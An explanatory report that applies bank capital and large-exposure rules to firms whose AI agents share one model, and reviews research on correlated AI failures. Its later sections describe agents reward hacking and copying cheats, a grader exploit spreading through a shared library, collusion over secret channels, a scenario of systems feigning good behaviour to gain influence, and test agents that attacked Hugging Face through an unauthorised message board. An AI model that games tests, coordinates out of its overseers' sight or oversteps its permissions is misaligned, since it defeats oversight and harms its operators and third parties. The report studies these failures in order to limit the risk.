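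The Basel Committee has replaced VaR with ES for banks' trading portfolios. Its *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) explains that the old 99% VaR did not account for losses with a probability below 1%, so banks had an incentive to hold positions that were fairly safe in normal conditions but could lose heavily in extreme ones. The new 97.5% ES is roughly equivalent to the old 99% VaR but also reflects the size of extreme losses. Banks must calibrate it to a period of severe market stress.

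The reform also limits how much banks can rely on diversification. They calculate ES with and without diversification across types of risk, such as interest rates and share prices, and use the average. Where there are too few market prices to model a risk, the bank must use a stress test instead. By that standard, a company with no record of shared failures should estimate what it would lose if every agent on Model A misbehaved at once, rather than rely on a modelled ES for those failures.

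The committee's short guide, *The market risk framework* (2019), estimates that the revised rules as a whole raise capital requirements for market risk by 22% on average. The Basel Committee has kept the single-factor formula for ordinary loans. That is defensible for a bank with many thousands of borrowers, because VaR and ES differ much less in such a portfolio. In the single-factor model with a PD of 0.1% and a ρ of 0.24, the illustrative company's ES would be about $1.45m, against a VaR of $1.0m.

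### Mortgage securities in 2007 and 2008

The best-known failure of correlation estimates involved securities backed by American mortgages. Financial firms pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the pool in layers, or tranches. The lowest tranche took the first losses, and the senior tranche lost money only after losses had wiped out the tranches below it. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford) explains how this could make many tranches far safer than the average loan in the pool. Investors regarded most of these securities as virtually risk-free, and the rating agencies certified them as such.

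The safety of a senior tranche depends heavily on the correlation between the loans. Vasicek lists designing such tranches as one use of the single-factor model. In an invented example, a pool holds many small mortgages with a PD of 5%, and its senior tranche loses money only if more than 20% of the borrowers default.

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that the senior tranche loses money |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01% |
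| 0.15 | 1.2% |
| 0.30 | 4.3% |

The expected number of defaults is the same in each row. But if Basel's correlation of 0.15 for mortgages were right, an analyst who assumed 0.05 would underestimate the risk to the senior tranche by a factor of about 110. The error would be easy to miss because the average loss on the whole pool would not change.

In 2007 and 2008, house prices fell across much of the United States at once, and borrowers in different regions defaulted together. Securities that had seemed safe because they drew on mortgages from many places turned out to depend on the same housing market. The Basel Committee reports that the diversification banks had estimated from pre-crisis data also disappeared elsewhere in their trading portfolios during the crisis. In response to the losses on securitisations, the Committee barred banks in July 2009 from using their own models for most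 securitisations they held for trading.

Analysts probably misjudged more than the correlation. In the invented pool, keeping ρ at 0.05 but doubling the PD to 10% raises the chance of a loss on the senior tranche from 0.01% to 2.0%, a larger increase than tripling the correlation produces. Heavy losses on senior tranches could therefore mean that analysts had underestimated the correlation, the PD or both. Similarly, if many agents failed at once, the company could not tell from that single incident whether it had misjudged how often its models fail or how closely its agents' failures are linked.

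The mortgage precedent is a good reason not to infer a low correlation from a quiet period. Analysts made that error despite having decades of data on house prices and defaults, and companies have far less data on agents. If the company's agents have so far made only unrelated mistakes, nothing may yet have triggered a flaw they share.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Investors had to estimate how closely house prices in Florida and Nevada would move together, but the illustrative company already knows which of its agents run on Model A, so a high correlation should surprise it less. The crisis also provides no estimate of ρ for agents and no evidence about how often AI models are misaligned. A lender could not call in its mortgages when house prices began to fall, whereas the company can withdraw the permissions of every agent on Model A, provided it notices the problem before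 the agents do the damage.

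## Large-exposure limits: capping what depends on one model

The Basel capital formula assumes that a bank's loans are infinitely many and infinitely small, so it leaves out how much the bank could lose on one very large borrower. Banks have failed because of such losses. The Basel Committee therefore has a second rule, the large-exposures standard, which limits how much a bank can lose if a single counterparty suddenly fails. The standard is a backstop to the capital requirement, and banks must meet both.

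### The limits

The standard sets its limits as percentages of Tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. The last column applies the same percentages to the $50m that the illustrative company can lose and still survive.

| Share of Tier 1 capital | What it means for a bank | Equivalent for the company |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Above this, check whether the counterparty depends economically on others | $2.5m |
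| 10% | From here, report the exposure to the supervisor | $5m |
| 15% | Maximum exposure of one of the world's most systemically important banks to another | $7.5m |
| 25% | Maximum exposure to any other counterparty | $12.5m |

A bank must also report its 20 largest exposures, whatever their size. If it exceeds a limit, it must tell its supervisor immediately and correct the breach quickly.

A bank at the 25% limit could lose everything it had lent to one counterparty and still have three quarters of its capital. The limit between the largest banks is lower because the failure of one can spread to the others. The standard gives no formula for either limit. The American version of the rule uses the same two percentages. *Banks feel chill of exposure from Fed’s SCCL*, a commentary on that version, asks how authorities can "put a number on safe".

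The standard is also stricter about recoveries than the capital formula. It does not multiply the exposure by loss given default (LGD). Guarantees and financial collateral such as cash can reduce the exposure, but buildings and unpaid invoices cannot, even where a bank may count them when calculating capital.

### When several counterparties count as one

A borrower could otherwise avoid the limit by borrowing through subsidiaries, so the limit applies to connected groups. The Basel Committee defines these as counterparties so linked that if one failed, all of them would very likely fail. Counterparties count as connected if they meet either of two tests.

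Two counterparties meet the control test if one controls the other. Owning more than half of the other's voting rights is enough to establish control. A bank must also consider less obvious forms of control, such as the power to appoint most of the board.

Under the economic interdependence test, two firms are connected if financial trouble at one would probably cause trouble at the other. For example, a landlord is connected to a tenant that provides at least half of its income, and a guarantor is connected to the firm whose debt it guarantees if it could not afford to honour the guarantee. Two firms that do no business with each other can also be connected, if both get most of their funding from the same lender and could not replace it. However, a bank may treat two closely related firms as separate if it can show its supervisor that one could find other partners or lenders in time to survive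 the other's default.

The shared lender is the closest parallel to a shared AI model. The company's purchasing agents and coding agents have different tasks, but all of them depend on Model A for every decision. The Basel Committee similarly requires a bank that invests in several funds with the same manager to add those investments together if misconduct by the manager could damage them all. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that European Central Bank researchers found a shared AI technology can expose financial institutions to common risks even when they use it for different tasks.

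A reasonable objection to grouping the agents is that one agent's failure does not normally cause another's. BIS's *Large exposures standard*, a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, describes connected counterparties as ones where a single failure could lead to "cascading failures of the rest". A misbehaving coding agent does not normally make a purchasing agent misbehave. The two only share a possible cause of failure, as firms in one country share a recession, and banks do not treat all those firms as one counterparty. In the single-factor model with a PD of 0.1% and a ρ of 0.24, one agent's failure raises the chance that any other given agent fails in the same year to only about 1%. With a ρ of 0.9 the chance is 44%, which is still not "very likely".

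The case for grouping agents therefore depends on failures that the single-factor model represents badly, where a shared flaw affects every agent on the same AI model at once. Banks have to prove that closely related firms can survive separately. A company should likewise treat all agents on one AI model as a group until it has evidence that they fail separately.

The exception for firms that can switch is much less useful for misalignment than for outages. If Model A stopped working, the company might move its agents to Model B within a day and lose little. But if Model A's agents misused their authority, switching models afterwards would not undo the damage.

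The control test matters when one agent can instruct another. If a coordinating agent on Model B could direct the purchasing agents, a flaw in Model B could cause bad payments even though the purchasing agents run on Model A. The company should then count the purchasing agents in both groups. The Basel Committee has the same rule for an investment that depends on more than one third party.

### The illustrative company against the limit

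The exposures below include 40% of the coding agents' unused credentials, the standard conversion factor.

| Exposure | Amount | Share of the $50m capacity |
|---|---|---|
| One refund agent | $50,000 | 0.1% |
| One purchasing agent | $200,000 | 0.4% |
| One coding agent | $640,000 | 1.3% |
| All agents on Model B | $5m | 10% |
| All agents on Model A | $52m | 104% |

Model A's exposure of $52m is more than four times the limit, while Model B's is just large enough to report. Someone who reviewed the agents one at a time would not see a problem. If the company counted the unused credentials in full, as it should when testing whether it could survive, Model A's exposure would reach $70m, or 140%. Subtracting the half of the $52m that the company expects to recover, which the Basel standard would not normally allow, would still leave $26m, or 52%.

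Two details of the standard would defeat its purpose if the company copied them. Banks need to look for economic links only when their exposure to a counterparty exceeds 5% of capital. The company's equivalent threshold would be $2.5m, and its exposure to each agent is well below that, so it would never have to check which agents share a model. The Basel Committee also exempts exposures between banks that last less than a day, to avoid disrupting payments. The purchasing agents can do their full $20m of damage between daily reviews, so the same exemption would remove them from the calculation.

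The company could comply by giving its agents less authority. Withdrawing the unused credentials would reduce Model A's exposure from $52m to $40m. Reviewing the purchasing agents' payments four times a day instead of once would reduce their share from $20m to $5m. The company would then have to limit the damage each coding agent could do to $150,000, down from $400,000, to bring the total to $12.5m, 76% below the original $52m. The limit on the coding agents would probably be the biggest sacrifice, because it restricts work that the company wants done.

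Alternatively, the company could spread the same authority over more models.

| Treatment of unused credentials | Total exposure | Models needed at a 25% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn | $45m | 4 |
| Counted at 40% | $57m | 5 |
| Counted in full | $75m | 6 |

With the $57m divided equally among five models, each would carry $11.4m, or 22.8% of capacity. The company could survive even if four of the five failed in the same year and it recovered nothing. At the 15% limit for the largest banks, it would need eight models.

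A firm can find five suppliers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial regulators internationally, lists 13 model developers as examples in its survey of AI use in finance, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Finding five models that do not fail together is harder, because models from different developers make many of the same errors. The FSB also warns that relying on too many providers can make a firm's systems complex and hard to manage.

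Combining measures may be cheapest. If the company withdrew the unused credentials and reviewed purchases twice a day, its total exposure would be $35m, and three models would be enough.

### A limit that needs no probability of misalignment

The large-exposure limit's main advantage is that it does not use PD. The company needs to know what its agents can reach, how much it can afford to lose and which agents should be counted together, all of which are easier to establish than the chance that a model is misaligned. The single-factor model could give only a very wide range for the company's bad-year loss, but Model A's exposure is 104% of capacity whatever the PD.

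When authority depends on an estimated probability, a manager who wants more authority has a reason to argue for a lower estimate. The Delegation Risk Framework's budget for expected harm has this weakness. A large-exposure limit would avoid it by holding each model to $12.5m whatever the estimate.

But because the limit ignores probability, it is the same for a carefully tested model and a carelessly tested one. Suppose the best available model has a 0.05% chance a year of a flaw that makes all its agents misbehave, and the next four have a 0.5% chance each. With all $57m on the best model and half of any damage recoverable, the expected loss is $14,250 a year. Dividing the authority equally among the five models raises the expected loss to about $117,000 and the chance of at least one failure from 0.05% to about 2%. In return, the most that the company could lose through one model falls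 from $57m, which would ruin it, to $11.4m. That is probably worthwhile for a company that wants to survive, but it will have more incidents. Banks combine the limit with a capital requirement that does depend on PD.

### Losses that fall on other people

A bank's capital absorbs losses before its depositors and other lenders do, so a limit that keeps the bank solvent also protects them. The company's $50m protects others in a similar way only when the company pays for the damage.

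Suppose a purchasing agent could divert $200,000 owed to a small supplier that can survive losing only $100,000. The exposure is 0.4% of the company's $50m capacity but 200% of the supplier's. A 25% limit based on the supplier's capacity would be $25,000. If the company compensated the supplier at once, the loss would become the company's own, and the limit should again be based on the company's capacity. However, the company might dispute the claim or pay too late to save the supplier.

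The company also has less reason to worry about such losses. Better Markets' *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the FSB from an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that institutions may have little incentive to manage AI risks when the harm falls largely on others. A limit based only on the company's own capacity would not correct this, and would let rich companies endanger more people. A company able to lose $5bn could let potential losses from a single model reach $1.25bn, regardless of who would bear them.

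A better limit would count every loss an agent could cause, including those the company would not have to pay for. It would be based on the victim's capacity to absorb losses wherever that is smaller than the company's. This works for suppliers and customers whose finances the company roughly knows. For harms that have no defensible price, such as physical injury, the company would still have to restrict the actions that could cause them.

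### Fine-tuned versions, new releases and unknown models

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further for a particular task. Two fine-tuned versions of Model A may have acquired different faults, but they could also share any unintended aim that Model A already had. Under the rule on fund managers, a bank may not need to combine funds with the same manager if the law requires someone else to hold the assets, because this separation prevents the manager from harming all of them. By the same reasoning, both versions belong in the same group as Model A unless the company has evidence that fine-tuning removed the shared flaw.

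The same reasoning applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. The FSB notes that they can reduce dependence on particular providers. But a company that buys agents from three suppliers still depends on one model if all three adapted the same one.

Successive releases from one developer are harder to classify, because a new release may share much of its predecessor's training data and methods, or the developer may have changed a great deal. The cautious choice is to treat them as one group, but a company can still limit the damage from faults that a new release introduces. If it moved Model A's agents to the new release a fifth at a time, the first batch would carry $10.4m, under the limit. Moving in batches helps only if the fault appears before the next batch moves, and it doesn't help if both releases have the same flaw.

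Often a company does not know which model it is using. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, only 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought from others, compared with 77% for systems they had developed themselves (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Banks face a similar problem when they cannot identify the assets behind their investments. If the amounts are more than trivial, the Basel Committee requires a bank to add them all together as if they belonged to one "unknown client", to which the 25% limit applies. A company could likewise treat all agents from suppliers that will not name their models as if they ran on one unknown model, with a combined limit of $12.5m. This would also give suppliers a reason to disclose the model, since they could then sell more.

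### Many companies and one model

A limit on each company does not prevent a large total across the economy. If 1,000 companies like the illustrative one each gave Model A $12.5m of authority, a single flaw could affect $12.5bn of authority without any company exceeding its limit.

The limit restricts the total somewhat, because the companies' combined exposure to Model A cannot exceed a quarter of their combined capacity. But each company's capacity includes what it could borrow quickly. If 1,000 companies lost a quarter of their capacity in the same week, many would try to borrow at once, and some could then afford to lose much less than $50m.

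Diversification within companies can also leave the total exposure to each model unchanged. Suppose there are five models and five companies, each with $57m of exposure. If each company relies on a different model, a failure of Model A can ruin one company without affecting the other four. If every company divides its exposure equally among the five models, the same failure costs each of them up to $11.4m and they all survive. The limit is valuable because it spreads the loss more evenly, but Model A's agents can still reach $57m in total.

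Better Markets argues that practices for individual firms cannot deal with risks that arise from many firms behaving alike, because no firm can see those risks from the inside. Its example is a fall in cryptocurrency prices in October 2025 that forced about $19.3bn of sales, which it attributes to trading algorithms selling at the same time. Those algorithms did not need to share a misaligned model, so the example supports the concern about similar behaviour more than the one about misalignment.

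Limiting the total would require someone to add up the authority that all companies give to each model. A developer can see how much its customers use a model but may not know how much money a password gives access to. Each customer knows, at best, its own permissions. A supervisor could collect the figures, as bank supervisors already do for large exposures.

### How financial supervisors treat dependence on AI providers

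Supervisors have so far concentrated on monitoring this dependence and making providers more resilient. In 2025 the FSB suggested that authorities track how many critical services depend on a single AI provider or on closely connected ones, and how long firms would need to switch. These indicators resemble the Basel test for connected groups and its exception. In the UK, the three model providers that firms named most often made up 44% of all those named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. Yet the FSB found little evidence that authorities were examining in depth how easily firms could replace an AI service. It also listed misaligned AI systems as a vulnerability, under a broad definition that can include inaccurate answers, but found it hard to identify specific indicators for them.

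The FSB followed this with guidance for financial institutions. Lai (2026), in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*, reports that the version released in October 2026 contains 12 sound practices. The law firm Linklaters described the earlier draft in *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*. It reported that one practice covers concentration among AI suppliers and plans for keeping services running, but that the FSB did not intend the practices as an international standard.

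The UK has gone further by overseeing some suppliers directly. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could disrupt many financial firms. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) lists the nine companies designated by November 2026. Four are the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and none is a specialist AI developer. The oversight covers only specific services, and financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their own suppliers. Wraight also reports that in the Bank of England survey, 40% of firms rated dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years. The business publication Raconteur reports that a group of financial leaders convened by the Bank of England attributed the concentration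 to "underlying characteristics of AI provision", which suggests that competition alone may not remove it.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets rules for the technology that financial firms use and gives regulators oversight of major cloud providers. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reports that regulators at a conference in Paris on 2 December signalled that this oversight could eventually extend to specialist AI companies. However, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited even when those providers are on DORA's list.

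None of these measures sets a numerical cap on how much a firm may entrust to one AI model. They mainly address the risk that a provider might stop working, for which backup suppliers and recovery plans are sensible remedies. But a misaligned model may keep working while its agents misuse their authority. A bank could therefore have an excellent plan for replacing its AI provider and still let agents on a single model make payments from all of its accounts.

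## Measurements of how often AI models fail together

The single-factor model needs a correlation, and depending on the value chosen, the illustrative company's bad-year loss ranges from $0.4m to $8.8m. Nobody has a long enough record of misaligned acts to estimate the correlation, but researchers have measured how often AI models give the same wrong answers, break rules together and copy one another's cheating.

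### Shared causes, spread and coordination

Many agents may fail together because of a shared cause, such as a flaw in the model they all run on or a false report they all read. Failure can also spread, as when one agent copies another's work. Finally, agents can coordinate by agreeing on a plan. The Basel formula represents only shared causes, because it has a single common factor.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) is an early account of how AI systems might fail together. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagined a society that relies on automated systems, some of which behave well only to gain influence. Eventually that society could no longer recover from a "correlated automation failure", and those systems would then have little reason to keep cooperating. Christiano expected the failure to start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few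 systems would go wrong and make the crisis worse, and others would then fail because conditions no longer resembled their training.

The systems in this account could all turn against people at once without communicating, because each would face the same change in incentives. A bank would also see wrong-way risk here, since the failures would come when recovery is hardest. Christiano added that a society good at stopping small failures might see no medium-sized ones before a catastrophe. There would then be almost no data for estimating a correlation.

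Later work separates the mechanisms more explicitly. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models share a vulnerability, from "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's errors. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, adds that something in a shared environment, such as a code repository that many agents read, could make all of them misbehave at once. Using several models helps against a flaw in one of them, but not against a false report that misleads all of them. Restricting communication between agents helps prevent errors from spreading and agents from coordinating, though it does not remove flaws they share.

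### How often models make the same mistakes

The largest study of shared errors is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

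Random choice is too low a baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would pick the same ones more often than chance. Agreement on wrong answers also doesn't measure how often two models are wrong at the same time, which matters more to a company that wants one model to keep working when another fails.

An error correlation includes that information. It is 0 if one model's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 if the two always fail together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured it for four small open models, which had to choose between a true and a false answer to each of 50 questions. The average error correlation was 0.68 between separate runs of the same model and 0.40 between runs of different models. The questions came from a test built around popular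 misconceptions, which may have raised both figures.

Copies of one model score below 1 because models choose their words partly at random. When Begin and colleagues reduced this randomness, the correlation between copies of one model rose from 0.54 to 0.85. Instructing ten copies to take different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, nearly as low as the figure for different models. The illustrative company's purchasing and coding agents might therefore share fewer mistakes than two purchasing agents would, even though both kinds run on Model A.

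Larger commercial models show higher correlations on harder questions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three companies' models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

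Some of this correlation arises because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not). Both models face the same outcome, so a surprising event gives both a large error in the same direction. If two models forecast coin tosses with unrelated random numbers that average 50% and have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. The comparison with human forecasters is fair only if the human figures include the same effect.

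### The effective number of independent agents

An error correlation shows how much a company gains by averaging over many agents. Suppose each of N agents makes an error with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

(1/N²) × [Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] = σ² × (1 + (N−1)ρ) / N

The average of M independent agents would have a variance of σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

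M = N / (1 + (N−1)ρ)

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 1.4 independent agents. At a correlation of 0.40, they count as 2.2. As more agents are added, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, but never exceeds it.

| Error correlation | Ten agents count as | Upper limit for any number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (middle of the human range) | 3.6 | 5.0 |
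| 0.40 (different small models) | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 (the same small model) | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.77 (average of the three companies' models) | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Begin and colleagues tested the limit in a simulated prediction market, in which copies of one model bet on the answers. The effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48 as the number of agents rose from five to 40. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%, a difference well within the margin of error, so the other nine agents did not measurably improve accuracy.

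If the two correlations from this study applied to the illustrative company, its 250 agents, weighted by exposure, would be equivalent to about 1.6 independent agents. Dividing the same authority equally among five models would raise the figure only to about 2.2. If the five models failed independently of one another, the figure would be about 7. The large-exposure limit would still cap the loss from a flaw confined to one model, but the company should not assume that the five models would fail independently.

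### What makes models fail together

The evidence is mixed on whether a company can get models with different weaknesses by choosing different developers. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by two percentage points on one leaderboard and seven on the other. They also found that the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when the models had different developers and designs.

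Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found the same pattern in trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. They then measured how closely what remained of each pair's trades matched. A pair's average score on general ability tests strongly predicted the match, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. But seven models yield only 21 pairs, so the study could easily have missed a provider effect as small as the one Kim and colleagues found.

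As models become more capable, they can fail together less often even as their errors become more correlated. Two models that are each wrong on 20% of questions, with an error correlation of 0.40, are both wrong on 10.4% of questions. Two better models that are each wrong on 5%, with a correlation of 0.70, are both wrong on 3.6%. A company should compare the rates of joint failure directly, since choosing by correlation alone would favour the worse pair.

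Similar behaviour is not always harmful. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that prices followed true values more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bet at random. The result reversed when every AI trader read false commentary claiming that the asset's value was overstated by 25% to 30%. Pricing errors then grew with the share of AI traders for each of the three models tested, and with only AI traders they reached five to seven times those of the random traders. The commentary was a shared cause of error outside the models.

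Developers commonly train models to give answers that people prefer, which may explain some of the similarity. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same models before and after this training. In one family, the error correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for a larger one. Developers use this training to make models better behaved, so it could reduce each agent's chance of failure while making the remaining failures more alike.

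Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to identify dissimilar models in advance. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could shorten two models' answers together, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. Answers with a similar structure compress better as a pair. On ten separate sets of test questions, pairs of models whose answers to the prompts were more dissimilar tended to share fewer wrong answers. The average correlation was −0.22 after allowing for ability and similarity of meaning. Groups of five models chosen for dissimilarity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally able groups. Such a test might help a company choose among several good models, but the correlation is too weak to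 treat the chosen models as independent.

### From wrong answers to broken rules

A wrong answer usually means that a model lacked some knowledge or skill, whereas a misaligned act requires enough skill to pursue an aim that nobody intended. Unrelated models may fail the same mathematics problem because it is hard, but misalignment has no obvious equivalent of a hard problem. Two developers' models could therefore make closely matched errors but have quite different unintended aims. Their errors could also differ while their unintended aims match, if similar training methods reward the same aims in both. The case for a high correlation is stronger among copies of one model, because they all have the same flaws, although an agent's task may determine whether a flaw ever shows.

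*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measures how often two agents both break explicit rules, which is somewhat closer to the kind of failure the company cares about. Rules in its framework can cover matters such as tool use and spending. In 18,000 test missions one agent handed work to another, and ordinary software checked whether each had kept its rules. When both agents were copies of the same model, both broke their rules on 90% of the missions where at least one did.

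Replacing the second agent with a different model weakened the link significantly. Choosing a model from another vendor did not weaken it significantly further. These failures are not necessarily signs of misalignment, since an agent can break a rule through incompetence, and some may have passed from the first agent to the second with the work. Still, the result suggests that a company should use a different model to check an agent's work, and that a different vendor is not enough evidence that two models fail independently.

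### Why an error correlation is not Basel's correlation

Basel's ρ, also called the asset correlation, links hidden scores and so is higher than a correlation between actual failures. How much higher depends on how often failures happen. If two agents each fail half the time and their hidden scores follow bell curves, an exact conversion exists, with the angle in radians:

asset correlation = sin(π/2 × error correlation)

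The next table applies it to the two figures from Begin and colleagues. The losses are the illustrative company's 99.9% value at risk, with a PD of 0.1%.

| Error correlation | Loss if used directly as ρ | Asset correlation after conversion | Loss after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | $2.0m | 0.588 | $3.7m |
| 0.68 | $4.8m | 0.876 | $8.2m |

Using the error correlation directly would understate the loss by more than 40% in both cases. The conversion is approximate because it assumes a 50% error rate, while the main model in the study was wrong about 30% of the time. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) calculated both correlations from 67 models' answers to the same mathematics problems. The error correlation averaged 0.53 and the asset correlation 0.78.

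The gap between asset correlation and error correlation is much wider for rare failures. An asset correlation of 0.588 produces an error correlation of 0.40 when agents fail half the time, but only about 0.09 when they fail 0.1% of the time. A company that monitored its agents for rare, serious failures could find a very low error correlation and wrongly conclude that the agents were almost independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues also show that common measures of joint failure can rank two arrangements in the wrong order if their agents fail at different rates.

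The converted figures of 0.59 and 0.88 are far above the 0.12 to 0.24 that Basel assigns to companies. They come from models' wrong answers, so a company should not treat them as estimates for misalignment. Still, what researchers have measured in AI models does not support Basel's range. For agents that all run on the same model, a value near 0.9 would be easier to defend than one near 0.24.

### Joint failures that the average correlation misses

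Even a correct asset correlation can give the wrong probability that all models fail at once. In Chen's study, all 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A single-factor model with the measured asset correlation of 0.78 predicts 2.1%, and using a separate correlation for every pair of models raises the prediction only to 2.3%. Chen attributes the gap to problems that every model gets wrong, which no set of correlations between pairs can represent. The estimate depends on just 17 problems, and a few faulty answer keys among them would exaggerate the effect, because models that answered correctly would be marked wrong.

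A low correlation can hide such an event. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of Model A's 150 agents has a 1% chance a year of failing independently, and that a shared flaw has a 0.05% chance a year of making them all fail. The error correlation between any two agents is only about 0.05, and by the formula the 150 agents count as about 19 independent ones. Yet all 150 fail together about once in 2,000 years.

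Bhardwaj and colleagues consider a company that fits a single-factor model to its agents' failures and uses it to calculate a minimum level of reliability. If the failures do not follow that model, more data of the same kind narrows the range around the wrong answer. They recommend directly measuring how often several agents fail together, then calculating the worst reliability consistent with those measurements. In a test with four agents working in sequence, measuring 14 such frequencies instead of 10 raised the reliability they could guarantee from 25% to 41%. The method requires joint failures that happen often enough to be measured, so it would not help with a flaw that appears once in 2,000 years.

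### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best evidence on spread, from 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code could not pass every test. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code pass the faulty test.

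Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents wrote their own code rather than pasting a teammate's answer.

Catching a cheat did not fully stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. Among agents warned by a teammate, 20% copied a cheat with no label and 82% copied one marked as accepted.

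Vaid also placed a single cheat in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the same networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate test, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation. The effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

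These results do not apply equally to all models. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

A failure can spread between agents within minutes. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind simulation in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems and had solved 37 of them correctly when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the method for exploiting it had spread through a shared library, and the group had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved. The illustrative company reviews its purchasing agents' payments only once a day, so a failure that spread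 this fast could reach many of its agents before the next review.

Misbehavior that spreads between agents is a worse credit risk than misbehavior with a shared cause, because any agent can start it. If Model A's 150 agents each have a PD of 0.1%, the chance that at least one misbehaves in a year is 1 − 0.999^150, or about 14%. If 94% of the others followed, the company would lose about $24m after recovering half of the damage. This would happen about once every seven years, for an expected loss of $3.4m a year, compared with $26,000 for the same agents without spread. If the agents were instead perfectly correlated in the single-factor model, they would fail together only once in 1,000 years.

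This is close to a worst case, because Vaid's agents all had the same problem, only cheating would pass every test, and the shared record contained a method that worked. A stolen payment would rarely appear in a shared record as approved work, but a payment that an agent had split to avoid review might, since each part would pass the automatic check and other purchasing agents could read the payment history. The company could reduce this risk cheaply by keeping agents from seeing one another's transactions unless they need to.

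### Deliberate coordination

There is much less evidence on agents that plan together. *Colosseum* (2026) describes small tests of whether agents collude without being told to. Giving two agents a secret channel changed both their actions and how collusive their messages appeared. Tests this small cannot show how often hundreds of agents would coordinate in ordinary work. Anthropic says it still has "a lot of uncertainty" about how agents interact at scale.

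In the largest known case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed the events from messages and transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

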